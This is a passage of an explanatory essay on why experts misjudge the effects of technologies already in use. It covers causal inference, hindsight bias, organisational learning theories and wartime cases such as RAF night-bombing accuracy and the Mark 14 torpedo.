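# Why expert communities misjudge the effects of technologies already deployed

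## What it means to misjudge a technology already in use

A deployed technology is one in routine use outside the test setting, such as a drug that doctors prescribe, a weapon that crews fly, or a chatbot that office workers consult. Its effects already exist, so in principle somebody could measure them. Yet the officers, engineers, doctors and regulators whose job is to know these effects have sometimes been wrong about them for years. Early in the Second World War, for example, British air commanders believed that night bombers were hitting their targets, when most crews were missing by miles. Some expert communities have credited a technology with benefits it did not bring, and others have overlooked effects it did have, good or bad.

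### Capability, use and effect

People arguing about a technology often mix up three questions: what it can do, how widely it is used, and what difference its use makes. Testing can show what it can do, and counting users can show how widely it is used. Its *effect* is the difference its use makes compared with the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without it.

In *The Shock of the Old* (2008), the historian David Edgerton uses the paper clip to show that a widely used technology can have little effect. Paper clips are everywhere, but without them people would staple, pin or bind their pages and lose very little. A technology need only be marginally better than the alternatives to spread. People who claim that a technology changed the world often assume, without saying so, that there were no alternatives. Edgerton cites a press article that imagined the world without computers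 and concluded that it would barely work. That would be true if every computer stopped tonight, but a world that had never had computers would have kept its punched-card machines and slide rules, and would have done many things differently.

Estimates of how much railways added to the American economy depend heavily on assumptions about what would have happened without them. In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel compared railways with canals and horse-drawn wagons. By his rough calculation, as Edgerton reports it, railways had added less than 5 per cent to US output in 1890, so without them the country would have reached the same output a year or two later. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) puts the loss Fogel measured at 2.7 per cent and adds another 5.5, because railways also encouraged production in counties that were using too few workers and materials. That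 calculation assumes that the US population would have been the same without railways. If fewer people would have settled there, the loss rises to 27 per cent. After sixty years the estimates still differ by a factor of ten, although nobody disputes what trains could do or how many there were.

Recent work on AI draws the same distinction. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) sorts evaluation methods by the questions they can answer. A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, can show how often a system gives the most accurate answer, but finding out whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work takes programme evaluation, the study of results in the field. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that a tool may create no value and only shift a burden, as when one person drafts faster and a colleague spends longer checking. According to *CIRCLE* (2026), the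 usual tests leave such wider effects largely invisible to the policymakers and organisations that must decide whether to deploy AI.

### Why the effect stays hidden after deployment

Routine use of a technology doesn't by itself reveal its effects, because an effect is the difference between two outcomes, only one of which happens. The statistician Paul Holland formalized this in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). If Y(t) is the result for a person *u* with the treatment and Y(c) is the result without it, the effect on *u* is Y(t) − Y(c). Nobody can observe both terms for the same person, which Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. One alternative is to estimate an average effect over a population, using some people to learn about Y(t) and others to learn about Y(c). The reliability of that estimate depends heavily on how people came to be in each group. A lottery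 leaves only chance differences between the groups, but in ordinary use people choose for themselves, so the groups may also differ in ways that affect the result.

Suppose an insurance company offers its 1,000 claims handlers a drafting tool that has no effect. Half of the handlers are experienced and settle 50 claims a week each. The other half are new and settle 30 each. Experienced staff enjoy trying software, so 400 of them adopt the tool, compared with 100 of the new staff.

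| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced handlers (50 claims a week each) | 400 | 100 |
| New handlers (30 claims a week each) | 100 | 400 |
| Average claims settled per week | 46 | 34 |

A manager who compares the two columns finds that users settle 35 per cent more claims. Every figure is correct and the effect is zero. In general:

gap between users and non-users = average effect on users + gap that would exist anyway

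For the insurance company, that is 12 = 0 + 12. The final term is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because the cases in view differ systematically from the rest. It can also work in the other direction. If mostly new staff had used the tool, the same useless tool would have seemed to reduce output by 12 claims a week. The manager could remove the gap by comparing experienced users with experienced non-users, but only because the company records experience. If the groups had differed in motivation instead, the personnel files would not have shown it. Giving the tool to 500 people at random would have put about 250 experienced and 250 new staff in each group, and both groups would have averaged about 40.

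A very similar real case in medicine is the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of the cholesterol drug clofibrate in men who had survived a heart attack. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* describes how men who took their capsules reliably were less likely to die over five years than men who often skipped them. This was also true in the placebo group, whose capsules contained no drug. People who follow instructions evidently differ in other ways that affect survival. A similar pattern appeared in a later aspirin trial.

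Effects are also harder to judge when they take decades to appear or are spread across society. From the 1970s to the 1990s, rich economies grew more slowly than in the post-war boom, while commentators insisted that information technology was changing everything. One economist remarked that it was everywhere except in the productivity data. Edgerton records two responses. Some people blamed the data, but the statistical offices checked their methods and decided they were capturing the effects. Others argued that the gains would come decades later. A technology can also have a large effect that its owner barely sees. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the railways captured only 7 per cent of the return they brought to society, so most of it would not have appeared in the companies' accounts.

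Anyone assessing a technology has to decide what to measure. A *proxy* is a quantity that is easy to measure and that people use in place of the effect that matters. For example, an insurer that wants claims settled correctly might count the claims settled per week. A handler who approves every claim will have the highest count, but it will include claims that should have been denied.

### How a wrong belief survives

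These difficulties give experts good reason to be unsure, but they don't fully explain why experts can be confidently wrong for years. Four mechanisms explain much of that error.

*Missing feedback* means that nobody observes the results of use, or that the results reach the people who judge the technology too late or not at all. If an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the customer may give up, and the claims handler never learns of the mistake. Sometimes organisations have the information but don't use it. Schwartz and colleagues note that many lack the skills to turn user reviews and complaints into changes in their AI products.

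*Doctrinal lock-in* occurs when an established view of how a technology works, or should be used, determines which evidence people gather and believe. In Edgerton's account, aircraft makers moved from wood to metal between the wars because they believed metal was the material of the future. Observers attributed the continued use of wood to eccentricity, and aviation historians later adopted the same assumption, although the wooden Mosquito was successful in the Second World War.

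*Organisational incentives* are rewards and penalties that discourage people from seeking, reporting or accepting some findings. The US Army Corps of Engineers helped to develop cost-benefit analysis in the early twentieth century, and Edgerton observes that it did so to justify its own waterworks. An agency in that position has little reason to look for evidence that one of its dams was not worth building.

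*Reliance on a proxy* causes harm when people keep basing decisions on a measure that no longer tracks the effect it stands for. For example, public leaderboards rank AI models by benchmark score, and Schwartz and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on them encourages developers to tune models to the test at the expense of robustness in real use.

The mechanisms also help one another along. A proxy is most tempting where feedback is missing, and doctrine often supplies the proxy.

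### When an error counts as a misjudgment

A belief about the effects of a deployed technology is a misjudgment if a later, better measurement contradicts it and the means to discover the error existed at the time, even if they were expensive or unwelcome. A measurement is better if it more closely estimates what would have happened without the technology, includes cases that earlier observers missed, or measures the outcome itself where they measured a proxy.

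A judgment counts as a misjudgment only if a measurement contradicts it, so disagreement alone is not enough. Fogel's low figure remains a contested estimate because his critics assume a different economy and a different alternative history, and no measurement has yet settled the matter. People must also have been able to find out that they were wrong, which excludes errors nobody could have discovered. Forecasts don't count either. Enthusiasts in the 1950s who expected atomic power to transform the world were guessing about machines that hardly existed, which is a different mistake from misreading the costs of a reactor after running it for ten years.

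Judging afterwards whether people could have known an outcome is risky, because the judge already knows it. Hindsight bias is the tendency to find an outcome more predictable than it was after learning of it. The classic demonstration is psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), in which students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events, such as the war that Britain began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five groups. The "Before" group read only the passage. The four "After" groups also read a final sentence that presented a different outcome to each group as the true one, so the sentence was false for three of them. All the students then estimated the probability of each of the four outcomes in light of the passage.

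In one comparison, students who knew no outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, while students who had read that the British won put it at 57.2 per cent. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened, whether or not the report was true. The mean increase was 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. Students who believed the British had won thought it important that British officers had learned caution from early defeats, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought this rather irrelevant.

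Two further experiments by Fischhoff put students closer to the position of a historian or an accident investigator. In one, he asked new students who had read an outcome to answer as if they had not, and they still rated it 9.2 points too high. In the other, students who had read an outcome guessed how other students had rated it without that knowledge, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

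Later research finds a smaller and less consistent bias. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 and found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which is roughly the same size on another scale. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a public catalogue of replications, lists one successful direct replication of the 1975 work and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and an effect of 0.60. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 after combining all the comparisons.

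The size of hindsight bias is uncertain, and good intentions seem to offer little protection against it. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might reduce it. Reconstructing old beliefs about a technology means looking for documents that predate the outcome, such as dissenting memoranda or rejected proposals for trials.

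### The trouble with famous failures

The best-known misjudgments are famous because they ended badly. Rigid doctrines and perverse incentives appear in one after another, which is not enough to show that they cause disasters. As the political scientist Barbara Geddes explained in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), studying cases with the same outcome can reveal what they have in common, but researchers must also check whether cases with a different outcome share those features.

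Geddes's simplest example concerns economic growth. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that all five governments kept labour under tight control while their economies boomed, and argued that the control helped. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries on a four-point scale of labour repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. The relationship disappeared, because slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often. She adds that even a complete sample can mislead if the failures have already dropped out of it. For example, a survey of eighteenth-century states cannot show the value of a sixteenth-century military innovation if the states that did without it had all been conquered.

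Case studies are still useful for other purposes. In *Insights and Pitfalls*, Collier and Mahoney accept that selection bias threatens qualitative work, and they warn especially about elaborate explanations built on extreme cases. But they also find that critics have trouble settling what the outcome is and which cases belong in the comparison. A close history of one failure can show how a belief outlived the evidence against it, but not how often the same doctrine or incentive did no harm. Learning that requires cases in which experts were right or too pessimistic, and counts that start from a whole body of practice. Reviews of medical journals, for example, have found hundreds of established treatments that newer trials contradict.

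No single kind of evidence covers both how an error arose and how large the effect really was.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime measurements | Whether a weapon did what its users believed | What the same resources would have achieved elsewhere |
| Histories of doctrine | How a belief formed and how its holders met contrary evidence | How common such errors are |
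| Official inquiries | Who knew what, and when | How many organisations had similar warnings and no accident |
| Re-tests of established products | Whether a product works in a controlled comparison | Why people believed in it, and whether it works for other users |
| Experiments with AI users | The effect of a tool on the people and tasks in the study | Effects on other work, over longer periods or with newer models |
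| Company data | What very large numbers of customers do with a product | What they would have done without it |
| Outside audits | Whether a company's evidence supports its claims | Whatever the company withheld |
| Government records | Which systems and incidents officials have registered | Unreported systems and incidents, and usually the effect itself |

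## Theories of why experience fails to correct experts

People who work with a technology every day see far more of it than any researcher who comes to measure it. In many trades this makes them excellent judges, so a theory is needed to explain why years of experience sometimes leave a wrong belief intact. Some theories focus on flaws in the results that reach the expert. Others focus on how organisations interpret those results, or on who would lose if the belief proved false.

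### When practice produces skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein tried to determine when to trust a professional's intuition. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition works. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both regard skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue calls up something the expert has stored in memory. This skill can develop only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the person can learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise depends on conditions that researchers can specify.

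Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could recognise a life-threatening infection in a baby before the blood test came back positive, and several of the cues they used were not yet in the medical literature. Stock-pickers fail the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict its future movements.

An expert's confidence doesn't show whether the conditions for reliable judgment hold. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had negligible value, but he remained just as sure about each case. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, even when the information is poor.

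They also argue that most professionals have "fractionated" expertise, meaning skill at some parts of a job and little at others. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail, and auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. People who use a technology are likely to have the same split, so their skill in operating it may not help them judge its effects. A bomber pilot learns within seconds whether the aircraft is flying level, but may never learn what the bombs did. A doctor sees that a patient recovered, but not what would have happened without the treatment.

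### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment *kind* if feedback is plentiful and accurate, and *wicked* if it is poor, misleading or missing. His best-known example is a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for detecting typhoid before the symptoms were clear. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and his predictions always came true because his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next.

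Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, sharpen the distinction by comparing the setting where people learn with the setting where they apply the lesson. The two match in a kind environment, apart from random noise, but differ systematically in a wicked one. For example, a manager who hires only people with high scores on a test never sees how low scorers would have performed. If the new recruits also get the best mentors, they may do well even if the test is worthless. Hiring more people won't necessarily expose the problem, since a larger sample reduces noise but leaves a systematic mismatch in place.

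A wicked environment can also make people too pessimistic. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which a manager drops a new process after an early bad result and so never collects the evidence that might have shown its value. A bad impression of an abandoned technology can last longer than a good impression of one still in use, because only continued use produces new results.

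### A worked example: crews who report their own hits

Suppose that bomber crews hit the target on 30 per cent of sorties. In the dark, with fires everywhere, they report success after 90 per cent of hits and 80 per cent of misses. These invented figures show how little people can learn from a large amount of experience.

| Out of 1,000 sorties | Crew reports success | Crew reports failure | Total |
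|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Misses | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

Crews report success on 83 per cent of sorties. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once the evidence is in, shows how often such a report is true:

P(hit | reported success) = (0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.325

A well-informed listener would put the chance of a hit at 30 per cent before hearing from the crew, and at about 32.5 per cent after hearing a report of success. The report barely changes the estimate because crews report success almost as often when they miss as when they hit.

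A commander who takes the reports at face value will believe that 83 per cent of sorties succeed, which is nearly three times the true rate. The statistical margin of error around the 83 per cent estimate falls from about seven points either way after 100 reports to less than one point after 10,000, so experience makes the commander far more certain of a wrong figure.

A more sceptical commander, who knows that crews exaggerate, is not much better off. If *h* is the true hit rate, the share of reported successes is 0.8 + 0.1*h*. It would be 80 per cent if every bomb missed and 90 per cent if every bomb hit. Doubling the crews' accuracy, from 30 to 60 per cent, would raise reported success only from 83 to 86 per cent. To infer the hit rate from the reports, the commander must know almost exactly how often crews report success after a miss. With reported success at 83 per cent, a commander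 who believed that figure was 82 per cent would infer a hit rate of 12.5 per cent, while one who believed it was 78 per cent would infer 42 per cent, and more reports would not show which was closer.

Photographs of 100 randomly chosen sorties would usually give an estimate of the hit rate within about nine percentage points of the true rate. Comparing the photographs with the crews' reports would also show how much the crews exaggerate.

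### Superstitious learning

Organisations can also draw the wrong lesson from outcomes they see clearly. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, argue that organisations store the lessons of experience in routines, such as rules, procedures and habits of thought. Staff repeat routines they associate with success and drop those they associate with failure. *Superstitious learning* occurs when people feel strongly that they have learned something but have misunderstood the link between their actions and the results.

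Experience is most likely to mislead experts when the results would have been much the same whatever anyone did. In a boom, or when targets are low, almost any routine will seem to work, and the organisation becomes attached to whichever one it started with. In a slump nothing seems to work, so managers discard one routine after another, perhaps including some good ones. Diane Vaughan describes a related process, the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs because no disaster has yet followed.

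In *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, Maurizio Zollo (2005) looked for this kind of learning in 167 acquisitions that 29 American banks made between the mid-1980s and 1995. Managers graded their past deals on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great". Zollo compared the grades with the buyer's share returns over three years, measured against companies of similar size and valuation. The correlation was 0.06, close to zero.

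Banks that rated their earlier acquisitions more highly tended to do worse on the next one. That could be regression to the mean, since unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. But the pattern was stronger at banks that had made more acquisitions, which Zollo takes as a sign that confidence grew faster than competence. It was weaker at banks whose past acquisitions were more varied and at those that had written their lessons into manuals and checklists.

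The study covers few banks, and share returns may be the wrong measure for some of the grades. A manager who called a merger "great" may have meant that the banks combined their computer systems smoothly. It is harder to explain in this way why high grades went with poorer results on the next deal.

### Competency traps

Practice makes people better at what they already do, which can make a better alternative look worse. Levitt and March cite studies of aircraft factories in which labour costs fell steadily as output accumulated:

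labour cost of the *n*th airframe ≈ labour cost of the first × *n*^(−*a*)

If the constant *a* is 0.32, for example, each doubling of total output cuts the labour needed for an airframe by about a fifth. A factory that changed its methods might have to start again near the top of a new curve.

Levitt and March call it a *competency trap* when good results with an inferior procedure keep an organisation from gaining enough experience with a superior one. Suppose a team produces 10 units of work a month with an old tool it knows well. With a new tool, it would produce 6 units in the first month and one more each month until output levelled off at 15. The team would fall 10 units behind over the first four months, match its old monthly output in the fifth, and recover the lost units by the end of the ninth. From the tenth month, it would produce 5 more units a month than with the old tool.

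A team that chooses by recent results never uses the new tool long enough to benefit from it. It tries the tool for a month, gets 6 instead of the 10 it got with the old one, and goes back. If the team repeats the trial a year later, after its skill has faded, it will get 6 again. Each trial correctly measures what the tool does for a beginner, so after five trials the team will be very sure, and wrong, that the old tool is better. A three-month trial would also fail, because the new tool would still yield only 8.

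Levitt and March note that the trap is more likely when people learn quickly which routine to choose, and less likely when they improve quickly at the new routine. A very large difference in potential between the routines can also overcome the trap. If the new tool had yielded 11 on the first day, one trial would have been enough to overcome it.

Foresight only partly protects learners from being misled by experience. *Revisiting the Competency Trap* (Denrell and Le Mens, 2020) shows mathematically that even a rational learner who plans ahead and explores as much as is worthwhile will come to favour options that start well and then decline over options that start badly and then improve, although both have the same expected value.

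People can easily see traps where there are none. Levitt and March give the standard typewriter keyboard as a familiar example, but in 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence that any rival layout was better. Keeping an old tool is a mistake only if the new one would give better results after practice, and someone has to practise with the new one to find out.

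### Unlearning and technological frames

Starbuck (1996), in *Unlearning Ineffective or Obsolete Technologies*, argues that people often can't take in new evidence until they have begun to doubt what they already believe. In the preceding theories, by contrast, better evidence would be mostly enough to correct experts. Starbuck's main example is the Swedish navy, which from the mid-1970s hunted Soviet submarines along the coast with depth charges and grenades. The navy ran dozens of searches a year, and none ended in a capture. The only Soviet submarine the Swedes caught, in 1981, had run aground by itself.

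The failed hunts didn't shake the Swedish navy's belief in Soviet submarines, because a small navy expected to lose to a superpower. Soviet denials only increased suspicion. In 1987, almost three weeks into a hunt, the seal expert Tero Harkonen suggested that playful young seals had set it off. The navy carried on for another ten days. New underwater microphones, acquired in 1992, showed that swimming minks sound like submarines, and in February 1995 the head of the armed forces said that the intruders had most likely been minks. He later reported overwhelming evidence of five foreign submarine operations since 1981, including the one that ran aground, but the number of hunts had implied far more.

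William Starbuck gives several reasons why technical experts may resist correction more than other people. Their income and standing depend on their speciality. Training also directs their attention. Swedish sailors, for example, had learned to interpret certain sounds as a submarine and rising bubbles as a diver, but had not been taught what animals sound like. Hierarchies add to the problem because good news reaches senior people more easily than bad news, and senior people tend to have the most out-of-date expertise.

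Starbuck also cites a study by Marcie Tyre and Wanda Orlikowski of how factories adapted to new production processes. About 60 per cent of the adaptation took place in the first two and a half months. Another 23 per cent came in a second burst that began around the eleventh month, when new equipment, new staff or some other change disrupted the routine. Users had quickly come to accept the faults that remained, and they reexamined them only after a disruption.

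Different groups may also come to view the same technology differently. Orlikowski and Gash's *Technological Frames* (1993) defines a *technological frame* as the assumptions, expectations and knowledge that people use to understand a technology at work. Managers may expect a new system to transform the business, while staff think its purpose is to speed up and control their work. Both groups could then judge it honestly and reach opposite conclusions because they are looking for different effects. Lynn Eden's similar idea of an organisational frame concerns the routines by which a whole organisation decides what to measure.

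Experts can keep a frame despite a good deal of contrary evidence. Levitt and March observe that when a policy fails, its supporters tend to conclude that nobody pursued it vigorously enough, while its opponents conclude that the policy was wrong. The same failure strengthens both beliefs. But frames are easy to find afterwards, which weakens them as an explanation. Whenever experts ignored a fact, a historian can say that their frame excluded it. Evidence of the frame in documents that predate the dispute can make the claim much stronger.

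### The certainty trough

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that the people most certain about a technology are those who are committed to it but only use the results of tests and research on it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie had studied how engineers and officials established the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The people who produce such knowledge are often unsure of it because they know about the assumptions and the missing tests, so confidence does not rise steadily with knowledge. People who are far removed from the work, or committed to a rival technology, are also doubtful. The title refers to a graph of uncertainty against distance from the production of knowledge, where the committed users are at the low point.

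Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for US president in 1964, was in the distant group. He favoured bombers and made the doubtful accuracy of missiles a campaign issue. Some missile engineers also had doubts, for different reasons, but officials who relied on the published accuracy figures had fewer.

Working closely on a technology doesn't guarantee good judgment about it. Myanna Lahsen interviewed and observed climate modellers for a study published in 2005, and found that they were sometimes less able than certain users to identify the shortcomings of their own models. People were also hard to place on MacKenzie's graph, because many both built and used models, and several groups contributed to each model. The trough describes how sure people are, not whether the builders' doubts are the right ones.

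### Collingridge's dilemma and regulatory capture

Governments face the same difficulties, and a correction may also cost a whole industry money. In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are clear, other things depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge therefore recommended choices that are cheap to reverse and whose errors are easy to detect.

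The dilemma explains why correction comes late even when everyone is honest and competent. But it slightly overstates how much is known at the later stage. A government may reach the point where change is expensive and still not know what the technology does, and the expense gives officials and companies a reason not to find out.

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees at the expense of the public. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. Later writers described less deliberate forms of capture, in which regulators may depend on companies for data, hope to work for them one day, or come to share their outlook. A captured regulator is likely to err in favour of the industry and to be slow to commission studies that might embarrass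 it.

Scholars disagree about how often regulatory capture happens. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued in 2013 that scholars had diagnosed it too readily, often because a decision happened to benefit an industry, though such a decision can also be correct. They wanted claims of capture to include evidence of what the public interest required and of how the industry had moved policy away from it. In many disputes about a deployed technology, nobody has measured its effects well enough to show what the public interest required.

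Regulators also have incentives to err toward caution. The public is more likely to hear about patients harmed by a drug an agency approved than about patients who would have benefited from a drug it delayed. Excessive caution by a regulator is therefore evidence against simple capture, although it may still be a misjudgment.

### Telling the theories apart

The theories overlap, and several may be true of the same organisation, but they make different predictions about who will be wrong, in which direction, and what would change their minds.

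| Theory | Who is most likely to err | Likely direction | What should correct the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wicked learning environment | Anyone who relies on the distorted results, however skilled | Too favourable if failures go unseen; too harsh if people quit early | Complete outcomes from a fair sample |
| Superstitious learning | Organisations with a long run of success | Too much credit for their own routines | Comparison with organisations that acted differently |
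| Competency trap | Practised users of an older tool | Too harsh on the newer tool | A trial long enough for people to become skilled |
| Resistance to unlearning, and frames | Specialists whose training or standing rests on the old view | Towards the old view, whether favourable or not | Disruption, outsiders or a change of leadership |
| Certainty trough | Committed users who did not build the technology | Too much certainty | Direct contact with builders and critics |
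| Collingridge's dilemma | Everyone at the start | Either | Time and measurement, though acting on the answer is costly |
| Regulatory capture | Officials close to the industry | Towards the industry's interest | Independent data, money and staff |

The most direct test is to give the same people better feedback and change nothing else. If their beliefs change quickly, the environment was the main problem. Hogarth and Emre Soyer did something similar in experiments where people watched a simulated random process play out many times. Participants then gave fairly accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. Kahneman's experience with the officer candidates is evidence against the environment being the main problem, since he had the statistics and still felt sure of his predictions.

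If incentives explain the error, officials may privately doubt a technology that they praise in public. In that case, more data will not change what they say, but a change in who is rewarded might. Internal memoranda are particularly useful for distinguishing incentives from a frame, which should appear in private papers as well as public ones because the people who hold it believe it.

Researchers can rarely isolate one cause in a real case. The Swedish navy got its new microphones in 1992, which suggests that better feedback exposed the error. But the public admission came three years later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and a different party had taken over the government. Starbuck thinks both political changes may have been essential.

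## Wartime measurements of weapons in service

Armed forces at war use their weapons every day and badly want to know whether they work, but the people who fire them often can't see the result. In the Second World War, the British Royal Air Force (RAF) misjudged how well its night bombers worked, and the US Navy misjudged its main submarine torpedo. The US Army did the same with its Patriot missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. In all three cases, somebody eventually measured the results more directly, and the organisation responsible for the weapon disputed the measurement.

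### The Butt Report

RAF Bomber Command began the war with daylight raids and lost up to half of its aircraft on some of them. War on the Rocks' *Aerial Bombardment and Hitting the Broad Side of a Barn* recounts that crews dropping propaganda leaflets over Germany at night met few fighters, although they had great trouble finding their way and sometimes crash-landed in neutral countries. The command moved most of its bombing to night. Returning crews said they had bombed their targets, and at first the RAF had no other evidence. If crews report success after most misses as well as most hits, as in the earlier worked example, even thousands of such reports reveal very little.

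By 1941 the RAF was fitting bombers with cameras that photographed the ground when the crew released the bombs. An analyst could compare the photograph with a map of the target. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, gave this job to David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet Secretariat. Butt compared 633 photographs from June and July 1941 with the crews' claims, and circulated his findings on 18 August.

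| Aircraft recorded as attacking the target | Share that came within five miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Any target, new moon | 1 in 15 |

Five miles was a lenient standard, since a circle of that radius covers about 79 square miles. The figures also leave out every bomber that did not report an attack, because of bad weather, mechanical failure, enemy action or failure to find the target. If 900 bombers set out, 600 reported an attack and 200 of those came within five miles, the success rate would be 33 per cent of reported attacks but only 22 per cent of the bombers sent. Butt noted that, for this reason, less than one-third of all sorties came within five miles of the target.

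Only some bombers carried cameras, so the sample was not random. But poor sampling would not easily explain why crews were six times as likely to get close under a full moon as under a new one, or why haze and anti-aircraft fire made them less accurate. One would expect these differences if crews could not see where they were. Post-war studies also supported Butt, finding that 49 per cent of the bombs dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 had fallen in open country.

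Senior RAF commanders replied that Butt's statistics were faulty. In September 1941 the Directorate of Bombing Operations produced its own study, based on the damage German bombers had done to British cities. The directorate estimated that 4,000 bombers could destroy the 43 German towns with more than 100,000 people, and Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, argued that such a force could win the war in six months. This forecast concerned a force that did not exist and did not address Butt's finding about the existing one. When Churchill expressed doubts, the Air Staff argued instead that bombing would at least weaken Germany enough for an army to return to Europe. Bomber Command kept its planned share of aircraft and materials.

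In February 1942 the RAF adopted area bombing, which meant aiming at whole cities. Cherwell supported the policy in March with a paper on the effects of destroying workers' homes. Patrick Blackett, the navy's chief scientist, thought its estimate of what bombing could achieve was 600 per cent too high. Sir Henry Tizard, another senior scientist, expected 7,000 bombers, not the 10,000 Cherwell had assumed, and thought only a quarter of their bombs would land on target. A. V. Hill, a scientist and Member of Parliament, pointed out that the worst month of German bombing had reduced British production by about as much as the Easter holidays did.

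Aiming at cities made accuracy less of a problem because the targets were larger. But the campaign then depended on how destroying houses would affect German output and morale, which Butt's photographs could not show.

### What operational research added

Butt's study was a single check by an outsider. Operational research made such checks routine by attaching scientists to military commands, where they analysed records of operations. Fighter Command had had a research section since September 1939. According to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), Bomber Command got one in September 1941, a month after Butt reported. Its head, B. G. Dickins, was also scientific adviser to the commander-in-chief, so he could take his findings directly to the person who could act on them.

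Dickins's section assessed the efficiency of bombing and studied bomber losses. It examined whether aircraft should fly close together over a target, whether pilots should take evasive action from heavy anti-aircraft fire, and whether gunners should open fire first. Crews probably had firm opinions on these questions, but no crew flew enough sorties to settle them. The section also trained its counterpart in the US Eighth Air Force, which began work in October 1942.

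Accuracy did not improve as soon as the RAF knew about the problem. In March 1942 Bomber Command first used Gee, which let a navigator work out the aircraft's position from the time difference between radio signals from ground stations. Photographs from that April's raids on Cologne, Dortmund, Hamburg and Essen still rarely showed the target, according to an official history published by the Government of Canada. A more accurate system, Oboe, entered regular service in December. Ground stations tracked the aircraft and told the crew when to release the bombs, but each pair of stations could guide only one aircraft at a time. The RAF therefore used Oboe mainly for the Pathfinder aircraft that marked targets for the others.

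### The Mark 14 torpedo

US submarines went to war in December 1941 with the Mark 14 torpedo, which the navy's Bureau of Ordnance had designed to pass under a ship and explode beneath the keel. A magnetic exploder was meant to set off the warhead when it detected the ship's magnetic field, and a contact exploder was meant to set it off if the torpedo struck the hull instead. The Bureau's confidence rested on two live shots in 1926, one of which failed (Matthews 2011, *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*). Two shots are very weak evidence, because a torpedo that failed nine times out of ten would still have a 19 per cent chance of at least one success in two attempts (1 − 0.9²).

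Later peacetime exercises could not reveal the faults. Cox (2017) explains in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that the navy never fired a production Mark 14 with a live warhead at a real target before the war. Each torpedo cost about $160,000 in today's money, and factories could not make enough of them. In exercises, an upward-pointing camera replaced the magnetic sensor, and the navy counted a success if the torpedo passed under the ship. A torpedo that ran ten feet too deep would still count, and the exercise could not show whether either exploder worked. The Japanese navy, by contrast, fired live torpedoes at target ships in extensive trials, and its weapons proved much more reliable.

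The Mark 14 torpedo had three serious faults, and each made the others harder to find. It ran about ten feet deeper than its setting, so it could pass too far below a ship to set off the magnetic exploder, and the captain would see only a miss. If he set it to run shallower, the magnetic exploder often went off early. Few torpedoes struck a hull while these two faults persisted, so few captains discovered that the contact exploder was also defective.

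Fixing one fault therefore brought disappointing results. Suppose a well-aimed torpedo has to pass three stages, and half of those that reach each stage fail there. Only 12.5 per cent will work (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If engineers completely fix one fault, the share rises to only 25 per cent.

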